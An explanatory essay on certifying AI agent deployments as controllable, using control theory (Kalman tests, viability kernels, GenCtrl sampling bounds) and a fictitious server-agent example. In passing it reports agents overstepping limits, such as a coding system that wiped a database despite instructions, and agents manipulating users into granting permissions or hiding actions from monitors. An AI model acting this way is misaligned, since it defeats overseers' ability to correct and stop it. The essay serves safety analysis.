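# Judging an AI deployment uncontrollable before it is used

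## What is judged, and what the verdict says

A system is controllable if a person or device outside it can intervene in how it works. Engineers assess a machine's controllability before anyone relies on it. Test pilots check whether an aircraft still responds to the stick near a stall, and car makers estimate whether an ordinary driver could cope if the power steering failed. If the result is bad enough, the machine stays out of service, or its makers limit it to conditions in which it is easier to control.

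AI agents raise the same question. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions with tools, such as repairing software, moving money between accounts or administering a company's computers. Before an agent is released, somebody has to decide whether people could still correct or stop it once it is at work. It is far from settled who may make that decision or what would justify refusing release.

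In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described the models as "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some of them thought the problem fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The article is good evidence that informed people hold this judgement, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Its sources are unnamed and it gives no test results,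 so an outsider cannot tell which controls failed or what access the models had.

For now, developers largely judge themselves. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a February survey of the evidence, found that outside checks on compliance were still limited and that no standardised external audits existed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, is voluntary. Courts can step in, but they come late. California sued OpenAI in November over loss-of-control incidents, and Linford (2026) puts their number at 80 in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*.

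### The model, the agent and the deployment

Mills's sources referred to models. A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, and by itself it cannot restart a server or make a payment. Developers turn it into an agent by adding memory, tools and a loop that lets it take many steps towards a goal. A deployment is the AI system together with its permissions, its surroundings and the people or devices meant to control it.

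This example, the server agent, and its numbers are fictitious. A company lets an agent administer 200 servers, on which it does 500 tasks a day. One task puts a faulty setting on a server, and the number of servers with that setting doubles every minute. Staff notice after 4 minutes, take 30 seconds to stop the agent, and can repair 20 servers a minute.

Very little in that description concerns the model. If the company let the same model read the servers' settings but not change them, the agent could not install faulty settings. If the company sent the staff home at night, nobody would be there to notice the fault after 4 minutes. Either change could reverse the verdict without any change to the model, which is the main reason for attaching the verdict to the deployment.

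The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats the risk of loss of control as dependent on a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Three features of that environment matter most: how critical the systems the AI interacts with are, its access to the world, and its permissions. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, which a customer service chatbot could not. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) bases its practical advice on nearly the same list, because researchers do not yet understand well how a model's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control, whereas a company can already restrict the permissions it grants.

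A change of use can remove a safeguard even if the system itself stays the same. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take the wheel when rain obscures the sensors. If the operator starts using the car to carry children, who can't take over, that safeguard is gone. Manheim and Homewood also point out that where to draw a system's boundary is partly a management decision. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can count as an automated line plus a separate check, or as one system made of machines and a person. They argue that an assessor should evaluate an AI together with anything outside it that constrains its output.

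A capable agent, however, may not stay inside the deployment that the assessor examined. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further permissions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the access a system can gain as well as the access it starts with. A description of a deployment therefore has to cover the permissions the agent could plausibly obtain. Findings about the model still count as evidence, since a model that conceals its actions from monitors in one setting gives reason for suspicion in every other. The Anthropic reply that Mills quotes makes sense in these terms, because internal use is itself a deployment and the Report classes AI research as a sensitive setting.

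### What it takes to be controllable

The closest thing to an agreed definition of controllability comes from *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It assumes that an authorised human or another external agent, called the controller, controls the AI system, rather than the system controlling itself. The controller acts through control points, which are the parts of the system's interface where an intervention can take effect, such as a physical switch or a software function.

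The system must then be able to do two things: represent its state to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and accept and execute the controller's instructions so that they move it from one state to another. For the server agent, this could mean a display of every setting the agent has changed and a stop command that its software carries out.

The controller need not be a person. In its material on human control of AI, the University of York describes an "automated off switch" for cases where direct human control is impossible but shutting down is acceptable. Computerised stock markets, for example, automatically stop trading in a share if its value leaves a set range. Before such a system begins operating, the assessor needs to be confident that the switch will work when needed.

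ISO/IEC also define the failure, which they call an out-of-control state. This is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions", whether because of a communications breakdown, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and the specification explicitly includes uncertain states. So if the staff cannot tell what the server agent has done to the servers, the state counts as unsafe, even though nobody has found a fault.

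As a test for release, though, the two conditions are weak, because they cover the interface and leave out the result. Failing either one is a serious problem, but meeting both is only the easiest part of showing that a deployment is controllable. A server agent with a perfect display and a reliable stop command would meet both, even if it had already broken more servers than the company could tolerate losing. The conditions also set no deadline, although the specification's introduction says that a handover of control should ideally happen within reasonable time limits. The condition on showing the system's state is slightly circular, because it relies on the notion of control it is meant to explain. Control engineers have a more precise, mathematical definition, based on the states into which a controller's inputs can drive a system.

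### Control and oversight

ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Regulation often uses "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood try to distinguish them. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, applied before or while the system runs. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them, or give people incentives to avoid future ones.

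On this account, a rule in the server agent's software that forbids it to change more than a few servers at once is control, and a review of the agent's logs the next morning is oversight. The staff who watch the display and can press stop fall between the two. They perform what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, which prevents harm only by triggering a control, so an alarm cannot prevent harm if the stop command doesn't work.

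Manheim and Homewood admit that their distinction is not always clear. They class red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, as oversight, although it comes before any failure in use. They do so because a discovered weakness remains until somebody acts on it. The distinction matters most for what a developer may offer as evidence. After-the-fact oversight can be enough where errors are easy to reverse, as when a bank spots a fraudulent payment in time to recover it. Where the damage is permanent, or happens faster than anyone can read the log, a promise of careful review afterwards does not support the claim that the deployment is controllable. Manheim and Homewood argue that passive oversight cannot prevent loss of control, and that meaningful supervision of any kind may be impossible for some systems.

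### Two definitions of loss of control

Official texts define loss of control differently, so an event that meets one definition may not meet another. The EU Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), applies the term to risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

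Stix and colleagues illustrate the gap with a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident fits the Code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it doesn't fit the Report's because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues used the Report's 2025 edition, where the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" left it unclear whether the definition covered cases in which recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases, but the database incident is still well outside the definition.

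*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new one and bases its incident response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". This seems sensible, since a response team has to know whether control can still be regained.

The Code's definition is more useful than the Report's for a judgement before use, because testers can try to direct a system, modify it and shut it down, and record how often they succeed. The Report's definition describes an outcome so large that nobody would want to produce it in a test. However, the Code does not put a number on "reliably", and it refers to the model, so a tester who followed it literally could overlook the permissions and the staff. The Report's section on loss of control covers active loss, in which AI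 systems undermine control measures, and sets aside passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The Singapore Consensus includes both. Passive loss would be hard to find before release, because it results from habits people form later.

Safety engineers have an older and broader notion of loss of control. In the method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, control is lost whenever a controlled system operates outside its safety constraints, the bounds within which it must stay. This can happen without rebellion or superior intelligence, even when every component works as its designers intended.

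In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that much of this literature discusses loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This may be too broad for certifying a particular machine, since a person could then lose control through a failed harvest. But they also make a point that any assessor needs, which is that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, the developer of the server agent's model may be able to withdraw the model from all its customers while the company's own staff cannot stop the copy that is damaging their servers.

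### The form of the verdict

A claim that an AI is uncontrollable is incomplete unless it specifies the system, its permissions, its environment and its controllers. The complete claim means that no available intervention keeps the outcome acceptable for that combination.

A little notation makes the claim exact. Let L be the set of situations that can arise under the proposed conditions of use, and A the set of acceptable outcomes. For a situation x in L, let U(x) be the courses of intervention open to the controllers, given what they can see and do from there. Doing nothing counts as one of them. The deployment is controllable within L if

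for every x in L there is some u in U(x) after which every possible outcome lies in A.

It is uncontrollable if

there is some x in L such that every u in U(x) leaves at least one possible outcome outside A.

Taken literally, "every possible outcome" includes the results of a meteorite strike, so any machine that could be hit would fail. In practice an assessor would replace the phrase with an agreed limit on the probability of unacceptable outcomes. Someone also has to decide what belongs in A, which is a value judgment that no test can settle. For the server agent, the company might accept an hour's outage on a few machines but no permanent loss of customers' data.

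A deployment is uncontrollable if its conditions of use include even one situation in which the controllers cannot regain control by any intervention, so an uncontrollable deployment may run well for months. To prove that such a situation exists, the assessor has to rule out every possible intervention, not just the one the staff tried. This is feasible when there are few interventions. If the server agent's staff can only stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or restore a backup, an assessor can check each option and every combination. The proof is much harder if the controllers can improvise.

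The assessor can then return one of three verdicts. A deployment is *shown controllable within stated limits* if the evidence supports the "for every x" claim, and L then becomes its operating envelope, the conditions and limits within which it may run. It is *shown uncontrollable* if the evidence establishes that some situation has no acceptable way out. In all other cases it is *not shown controllable*.

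People easily mistake "not shown controllable" for "shown uncontrollable". "Not shown controllable" describes the evidence, so further testing can change it to either of the other verdicts even if the deployment stays the same. "Shown uncontrollable" is a verdict on the deployment itself. If the proof is sound, further testing can't overturn it, and the developer has to change the deployment by removing a permission, adding a faster controller, or narrowing the conditions of use until the fatal situation can no longer arise. A developer who confuses the two verdicts may spend months testing a design that needs rebuilding, or scrap one that only needed a better test.

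If staff in a test follow the agreed emergency procedure and the server agent still does unacceptable damage, the failure refutes the claim that this procedure is good enough. It does not yet show that the deployment is uncontrollable, because another procedure might have worked. The accounts in Mills that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models are probably best read as claims that nobody has shown those models to be controllable. Supporting the stronger phrase, "if not impossible", would require an account of which interventions people tried and why no others could succeed, and the sources offered none in public. Insiders who think the problem is fixable and those who do not could therefore agree on today's verdict while disagreeing about what further work would achieve.

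"Not shown controllable" can still be a sufficient reason to withhold release, depending on who carries the burden of proof. Manheim and Homewood place it on the developer or deployer, who must argue that the methods of supervision suffice for the risks in question and cannot do so merely by stating that a human is in the loop. Developers have already acted on a related lack of evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show their new models had crossed dangerous-capability thresholds, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

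### Uncontrollable and unsafe

None of these verdicts is a verdict on safety. The potential effects of losing control of an AI system depend on its powers and objectives, as the House of Lords Library notes, and some systems have hardly any power to do harm. Manheim and Homewood mention *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure in which a language model makes up the story as the player goes along. Control and oversight are arguably unnecessary there, they write, because the underlying models have their own protections against dangerous material and the game adds little risk. Imagine a version of such a game that nobody can steer or halt in the middle of a story. If the acceptable outcomes are those in which the plot follows a script, the game is uncontrollable. If they are those in which nobody comes to harm, doing nothing already secures them, and the lack of a stop button is a defect of no great interest.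 (Manheim and Homewood add a caution that developers find it easy to call entertainment harmless without thinking about what they have made.)

A system can just as easily be controllable and dangerous. A demolition excavator responds to every movement of its levers and stops when the operator lets go, but the operator can still use it to knock down the wrong house. Similarly, an AI agent that carried out each instruction promptly and stopped on command would be dangerous if its user wanted to empty other people's bank accounts. It would still be fully controllable by the standard of its authorised controller. An assessor would be right to judge it controllable, but would still have to ask who was going to control it.

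## Whether the system can be steered and observed

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, inputs and outputs. The state is everything about the machine at one moment that, together with later inputs, determines what it will do next. An aircraft's state includes its height, speed and nose angle. The inputs are what the controller can change, such as the position of the stick, and the outputs are what the instruments show. For the server agent, the state includes the settings on all 200 servers, the agent's memory and any data it has copied. The inputs are sending the stop command, withdrawing passwords and restoring backups, and the outputs are the display and the logs.

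The engineer Rudolf Kalman, whose definition Gilbert (1963) quotes, called a system controllable if some control action can take it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. Nobody could test every pair of states, but for one large class of machines Kalman found a short calculation that shows whether a machine is controllable.

### Kalman's rank test

The class consists of linear systems. In the simplest kind, the next state is a fixed multiple of the present state plus a fixed multiple of the input:

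x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here x(k) is the state after k steps and u(k) is the input at that step. The matrix A describes how the machine moves by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. Starting from x(0), the state after one step is A x(0) + B u(0), and after two steps it is A²x(0) + AB u(0) + B u(1). The controller can therefore push the state only in the directions B, AB, A²B and so on. If the state has n variables, the first n directions are enough, because every later one is a combination of them. Kalman's test puts them side by side in the matrix

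[B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

and counts how many are independent of one another, which is the matrix's rank. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n.

Take a system with two variables whose input touches only the first, so that A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Written out, this is

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + u(k)

x₂(k+1) = 2x₂(k)

Since AB is also (1, 0), the rank is 1, whereas controllability requires 2. The controller can set the first variable to any value, but the input does not appear in the second equation. If x₂ starts at 1, it doubles at each step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps, whatever the controller does. If the machine is only acceptable while x₂ stays below 1,000, and x₂ can start at 1, this calculation is enough for the verdict "shown uncontrollable". An engineer can do it from the drawings, before anybody builds the machine.

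Now suppose the input acts on both variables, so B = (1, 1). Then AB is (1, 2), and the two directions are independent, so the rank is 2. An input of −4 followed by an input of 4 takes the system from the state (0, 1) through (−4, −2) to (0, 0). One control can steer two variables, provided they respond to it differently over time.

A system can still be uncontrollable when the input affects every variable. If A = diag(2, 2) and B = (1, 1), then AB = (2, 2), which is just twice B. Each input shifts both variables by the same amount, so any difference between them doubles at every step. A company whose only command changes all its servers at once has a similar problem, because it cannot correct one server without disturbing the others.

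The test assumes that the controller can apply inputs of any size at every step, so a machine can pass it and still go out of control because a correction is too weak or too late. The test also requires knowing A and B. Nobody has anything comparable for a modern AI model, and the model is not linear.

### What the outputs reveal

Steering also depends on knowing the system's state. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its state from its inputs and outputs. Suppose the only instrument on the machine with A = diag(1, 2) reads x₁. Its readings will be the same whether x₂ starts at 0 or 1,000, however long the engineer waits. If the instrument reads the sum of the two variables instead, and the controller applies no input, the first reading is x₁ + x₂ and the next is x₁ + 2x₂, so subtracting the first from the second gives x₂. The test for observability is again a rank calculation,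 with a matrix for the instruments in place of B, and Gilbert remarks on how closely the definitions of controllability and observability resemble each other.

Kalman (1963) warned that many errors had come from treating a system as equivalent to its transfer function, the rule that relates its inputs to its outputs. The transfer function omits any part of the system that the inputs cannot affect or the outputs do not reveal. The warning applies to tests of AI agents, many of which record only inputs and outputs. If the server agent had saved instructions to itself in a file that no display shows, its answers might look normal until it read the file.

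Full controllability and observability are often too much to ask, so MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) gives two weaker conditions that engineers can accept instead. A system is stabilizable if the controller can steer every part of its motion that would not die away by itself, and detectable if the outputs reveal every such part. A system that meets both conditions may still have motion that the engineer can neither see nor influence, but that motion dies away by itself.

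In the first example, changing the 2 in A to ½ makes the second variable halve at each step. The rank is still 1, so the system still fails Kalman's test, but it is now stabilizable. Kia explains in *Linear Systems I* that a change of coordinates splits any linear system that fails the test into a part that the input can steer and a part that it cannot. The engineer then only has to check whether the part that cannot be steered decays to zero. If it does, Friedland notes in a textbook, an engineer can often safely ignore it.

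So a failed rank test alone is not a reason to refuse a machine. By the same reasoning, an AI agent could be given a password that the company cannot withdraw, provided it expires within an hour and an hour of misuse is tolerable.

### States from which the system can stay safe

A certifier rarely needs a machine that can go from anywhere to anywhere. It matters more whether the machine can stay within limits, and for this engineers use sets of states. The reachable set from a given start contains every state, or every output, that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce. The viability kernel contains the states from which some sequence of inputs keeps the system within its limits for ever. If K is the set of states within the limits, and U the set of permitted inputs, then

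V = {x(0) in K : there are inputs u(0), u(1), … in U that keep x(k) in K for every k}

*VBOC* (2023) uses this definition for a robot arm, whose joints have to stay within certain positions and speeds.

The kernel can be much smaller than K. In the example with A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0), if both variables must stay between −10 and 10, only states with x₂ exactly 0 belong to the kernel. A machine that starts at x₂ = 0.01 seems to be far from the limit and stays within it for nine steps, but at the tenth x₂ reaches 10.24. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) makes the same distinction for machines in general, since a controller may be able to avoid failing at the next step from a state where failure within some finite time is already certain. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake and the farms beside it. From a state outside the kernel,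 even the most severe control cannot keep that system within its limits, and either the lake becomes choked with nutrients or the farming becomes unsustainable.

Engineers also ask whether a system that has left its safe states can be brought back. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the capture basin of a target as the states from which some choice of controls brings the system to the target in finite time. If the target is the set of safe states, the capture basin is the recoverable set.

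These definitions require only that some sequence of inputs works, but a controller who does not know what will happen next may be unable to pick it. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) therefore uses a stricter kernel, in which a single strategy must keep an epidemic within its limits in every scenario the modellers allow for. The strategy may respond to events as they happen, but it may not depend on foreseeing them. This is the version that fits AI agents, because the controller cannot count on the agent to make the choice the controller needs. It also matches the earlier definition of a controllable deployment, which required an intervention after which every possible outcome is acceptable. If acceptable means staying within the limits forever, the robust kernel is the largest set of situations in which such an intervention exists.

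*Beyond Basins of Attraction* gives a simple procedure for finding the kernel when the system has a manageable number of states. The procedure starts with all the states from which the controller can avoid immediate failure. It removes each action that leads outside the remaining set, then each state with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes that computing the kernel for larger systems is not easy in general. A language model's state includes the whole text of the conversation so far, so nobody can list all its states, and researchers have had to estimate reachable sets by experiment.

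### From single words to controllable sets

Two papers from 2023 brought this vocabulary to language models. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued mathematically that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, though with small probability, and that an adversary could therefore steer it anywhere. They recommended safeguards that act before the conversation enters an undesirable region, much as a path planner keeps a robot away from obstacles.

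*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether short prompts could make a language model produce a chosen next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm searched for up to ten tokens to place before a passage from Wikipedia. The search succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely. For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens, it succeeded 46.43% of the time with one model, Falcon-7b. Some tokens from the bottom of the ranking became the most likely output after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. An output that is unlikely under ordinary conditions may therefore still be reachable with the right prompt.

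Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on control. For a single self-attention layer, the component of a language model in which tokens exchange information, they gave a condition under which no control input of a given length can produce a given result. The condition excludes fewer results as the input gets longer. A certifier would want this kind of proof, but it covers only one layer, and a language model has many layers and takes its own output as further input.

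In *GenCtrl* (January 2026), Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues extended the approach to whole dialogues and to models that produce images. They treat a conversation as a control process that begins with a starting prompt and takes the user's later messages as inputs. A measuring program gives each answer a score, such as how formal it is. They divide the range of scores into N cells and ask which cells the user can reach. The controllable set consists of the cells reachable from every starting prompt or, in the version they estimate, from at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts.

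Their method needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings. From each starting prompt it draws inputs at random, runs the dialogue and notes which cells the answers fall into. A cell counts as reachable if a random input lands in it with probability at least p. The chance that m independent samples all miss such a cell is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss one or more of the N cells is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen error δ₁, it suffices to draw

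m ≥ max(N, log(δ₁/N) / log(1 − p))

samples. This is their first theorem. The second gives the number of starting prompts. The method keeps only the cells that it reached from all k of them, and a cell that fewer than 1 − α of starting prompts can reach would survive with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, provided the estimate for each start is accurate. With ε as the tolerated size of the error in the final set, and δ₂ as the permitted chance of exceeding it, the theorem requires

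k ≥ log(εδ₂) / log(1 − α)

starting prompts. The overall confidence is then at least (1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₁)ᵏ.

For a certifier the simplest case has two cells, safe and unsafe, which Cheng and colleagues suggest as a way to keep the numbers manageable. Let p = 0.01, δ₁ = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ε = δ₂ = 0.05. Then

m ≥ log(0.0005) / log(0.99) ≈ 756.3, so 757 samples from each start

k ≥ log(0.0025) / log(0.9) ≈ 56.9, so 57 starting prompts

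confidence ≥ 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷ ≈ 0.897

The whole test takes 757 × 57 = 43,149 dialogues and gives a joint confidence of just under 90%. Running that many is affordable for short chats, but it would be slow and expensive for an agent whose every task has to run in a realistic copy of a company's network.

Cheng and colleagues tested the first theorem on a real model, in a setting where it calls for 104 samples. Over 200 repetitions, about 40 samples were enough to give the promised confidence, so the formula is conservative, but not excessively. The paper's arithmetic needs rechecking, however, because in an example about toxic language, with N = 8, p = 0.001 and a permitted error of 0.05, it recommends at least 2,204 samples, while the theorem gives about 5,073.

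### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, three small language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) tried to write a story at a requested level of formality between 0 and 1. A separate program scored each story. If a story missed the requested level, the user's next message gave the requested level and the level produced, and the model tried again, for up to five turns.

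With no examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a November article presenting the results to control engineers, reports that Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the range. When the prompt included five example stories at different levels, the sets for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range, but SmolLM3-3B's still did not. Qwen3-4B followed the request most closely, with a median error of 0.09.

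The models often overshot even though the feedback gave the size and direction of their error. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to produce a text that was 96.31% formal and began with one that scored 99.72%. It then offered "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", replaced "at once" with "immediately" and then with "without delay", and returned to "at once" after the fourth correction. Its scores stayed near 99.6%.

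Success at one task also did not reliably predict success at another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7% of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average word length. Gemma3-4B covered 61% on that task but did not reach full coverage when the only options were an even or an odd number.

Cheng and colleagues asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background and had another program count them. The best model, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9, but its median error was 3.52 objects. The results also varied widely with the kind of object.

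In Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality range rose steadily with size, but the match between request and result improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the largest model had an average error of about 0.25, compared with the 0.33 expected from random answers. These models are all far smaller than the ones companies now use as agents, so the figures don't show how steerable today's agents are. They do show that an assessor has to measure controllability for each task rather than infer it from general ability.

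Full coverage also doesn't mean that a user can control the output. When the task was to produce an image with a given colour saturation, FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, covered the whole range, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Some request produced each level of saturation, but it was hardly ever the request for that level.

### What a certifier would get from this

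The method is well suited to testing whether users can obtain something they need. For example, a certifier might want to know whether a typed instruction can make an agent abandon its task. One success from a given starting point proves that it can from there. If 757 samples from that starting point include no success, the certifier can conclude, with a stated confidence, that instructions of the kind sampled work less than 1% of the time. This would refute a developer's claim that such instructions are an adequate control, but it would not show that the deployment is uncontrollable.

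The controllable set can be misleading when the goal is to show that something harmful cannot happen. A model that can produce both safe and unsafe answers from every starting prompt covers both cells, which is the best possible score. A certifier would want half coverage, with the safe cell reachable from every starting prompt and the unsafe cell from none. The method also keeps only the cells it reached from every starting prompt, so an unsafe answer that turned up from 56 of the 57 would be left out of the final set. To rule out harmful outcomes, a certifier needs to count every cell reached from any starting prompt.

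Even then, the guarantee does not cover outcomes rarer than p. If one in 200 of the server agent's tasks (0.5%) ended in an unsafe action, that would fall below the 1% threshold, and the theorem would not guarantee that the samples had revealed it. At 500 tasks a day, it would happen two or three times daily. Lowering p helps, but the number of samples needed rises steeply for very rare failures.

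The guarantee also depends on where the samples come from. *GenCtrl* states in its limitations section that its guarantees apply to one choice of inputs, starting prompts and measuring program, and do not transfer to another. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose certificates of this kind as a tool for regulators. Their claim that such a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution" goes too far and conflicts with *GenCtrl*, which Amo Alonso co-wrote. The theorems are "distribution-free" in that they hold whatever the distribution of prompts looks like, but their conclusions are still about the distribution that the tester sampled. An attacker would not draw prompts at random from it. Bhargava and colleagues found their most striking prompts with a search algorithm, and random sampling would have been very unlikely to find them.

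Kalman's warning also applies here, because the method measures outputs and not the state. Staff could probably prompt the server agent to report that all 200 servers have the correct settings. That report would then be in the reachable set of outputs, but the servers might be in any condition. To certify an agent, the measuring program would have to inspect the servers themselves. Amo Alonso and Pavone also acknowledge that someone who supervises an agent through prompts sees only what it does, after its internal processing has finished, and cannot read or change the state of the world it acts on. They recommend such supervision as a last line of defence, behind controls that work inside the model.

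### Wrong settings and leaked data

The older ideas are more immediately useful for the server agent than the sampling theorems, because many of its important states are easy to describe. For example, if a server has a wrong setting, the company has a control point that lets staff restore the previous one, and the display shows whether they have succeeded. This part of the state is both steerable and observable, leaving aside whether staff can restore the setting fast enough.

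Data that has left the company is different. Let x be the number of customer records in the hands of outsiders. The agent can increase x, but no command, password change or backup reduces it. In the notation of the rank test, this is a variable with a 1 in A and a 0 in B: it doesn't grow by itself, but it never dies away either, so even the milder condition of stabilizability fails. (A leaked password is less serious. The company can't recover it, but by changing the password it can make the copy worthless.)

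Suppose the company tolerates wrong settings for a while but no leak of customers' data. The striking-out procedure begins with every state in which nothing has leaked. It first strikes out any state in which the data is already on its way to an outside address, because no command can call it back. It then strikes out the states in which the agent holds the data and has an open outside connection. Staff could still close the connection, but they take 4 minutes to notice a problem and the agent could send the data in seconds, so no strategy prevents a leak in every scenario.

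Which states remain depends on whether the agent can open outside connections. If the network blocks them and the agent cannot change that, it can keep working, even with wrong settings, without coming near a struck-out state. If the agent can open such a connection and copy the data by itself, it can move from ordinary work to a struck-out state before anybody reacts. The procedure then removes every state in which the agent is running, even if it has never leaked a record, and leaves only those in which it is switched off.

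## Whether correction can arrive in time

Kalman's test doesn't limit how large the controller's inputs can be or how long correction can take. An older definition, which takes account of both, comes from the process engineers John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols, who in 1943 defined controllability as "the ability of the process to achieve and maintain the desired equilibrium ...". Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, quote this definition and regret that Kalman's narrower one replaced it in the 1960s. Most industrial plants run satisfactorily without being controllable in Kalman's sense, and some systems that pass his test, such as a row of connected tanks, can't be controlled acceptably in practice.

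Skogestad and Postlethwaite call a system controllable if some controller can keep its outputs within specified bounds, despite unknown but limited disturbances, using the available inputs and measurements. Controllability in this sense is a property of the system alone, so a better controller cannot make an uncontrollable system controllable. Engineers have to change the system, for example by moving a sensor, adding a valve or installing a tank that damps disturbances, or settle for a less demanding objective.

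Most engineers assess controllability by running many simulations, but each simulation needs a particular controller. Skogestad and Postlethwaite point out that if the results are bad, the engineer never knows whether the fault lies in the system or in that controller. A limit calculated from the system alone avoids this problem.

For the server agent, someone has to decide which delays belong to the controlled system. Staff take 4 minutes to notice a fault. Part of that time may pass before the display shows the fault, and the rest before anyone understands what the display shows. Training can shorten only the second part. If the display were updated every 5 minutes, even staff who understood it instantly would sometimes learn of a fault 5 minutes late.

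### The simplest limit

Let x be the size of a deviation, such as the number of servers with a wrong setting. Left alone, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, with constant p. The controller removes it at a rate u, which cannot exceed U:

dx/dt = px − u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ U

Even at full effort the controller can reduce x only if px is less than U, so recovery is possible only while

x < U/p

Above U/p, the deviation grows faster than the controller can remove it, and the gap widens as x increases. Waiting therefore makes recovery harder. If the deviation starts at x₀ and correction begins after a delay d, it has grown to x₀e^(pd) by then. The condition becomes

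x₀e^(pd) < U/p

The delay appears in the exponent, whereas the strength of the correction only multiplies the limit.

For the server agent, suppose that the servers copy settings from one another, so a fault keeps spreading after the agent has stopped. The number of faulty servers doubles every minute, so p = ln 2, or about 0.693 per minute. Staff can repair 20 servers a minute, which makes the limit 20/0.693, or about 29 servers. They start repairs after taking 4 minutes to notice the fault and 30 seconds to stop the agent. By then, one faulty server has become 2^4.5, or about 23. This is below the limit, so the staff can clear the fault, which takes them a little over 2 more minutes.

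With a delay of 5 minutes, one faulty server becomes 32. The staff repair 20 servers in the next minute but still fall behind, and in this model the fault reaches all 200 servers less than 6 minutes after repairs begin. The staff can catch up only if the delay is shorter than 4 minutes 51 seconds, so a delay of 4 minutes 30 seconds would leave them 21 seconds to spare.

The same formula shows which improvements are worth paying for.

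| Deployment | Limit U/p | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 29 servers | 4 min 51 s |
| Fault starts on two servers | 29 servers | 3 min 51 s |
| Staff repair 40 servers a minute | 58 servers | 5 min 51 s |
| Fault doubles every 2 minutes | 58 servers | 11 min 42 s |

Halving the rate of spread, perhaps by making servers wait before they copy a setting, gains almost seven minutes, compared with one minute for doubling the repair team.

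A company may find the damage unacceptable well before it reaches the limit for recovery. If it could tolerate at most 10 faulty servers at once, repairs would have to begin within 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the present staff would be too slow.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes an endless supply of healthy servers, but the company has only 200. If the spread slows in proportion to the share of servers already affected, the limit rises from 29 to about 35 and the longest tolerable delay rises to about 5 minutes 24 seconds, so a 5-minute delay would be survivable. The simple formula therefore underestimates the tolerable delay here. If half a minute could change the verdict, an assessor needs a model that accounts for the limited number of servers before calling the deployment uncontrollable.

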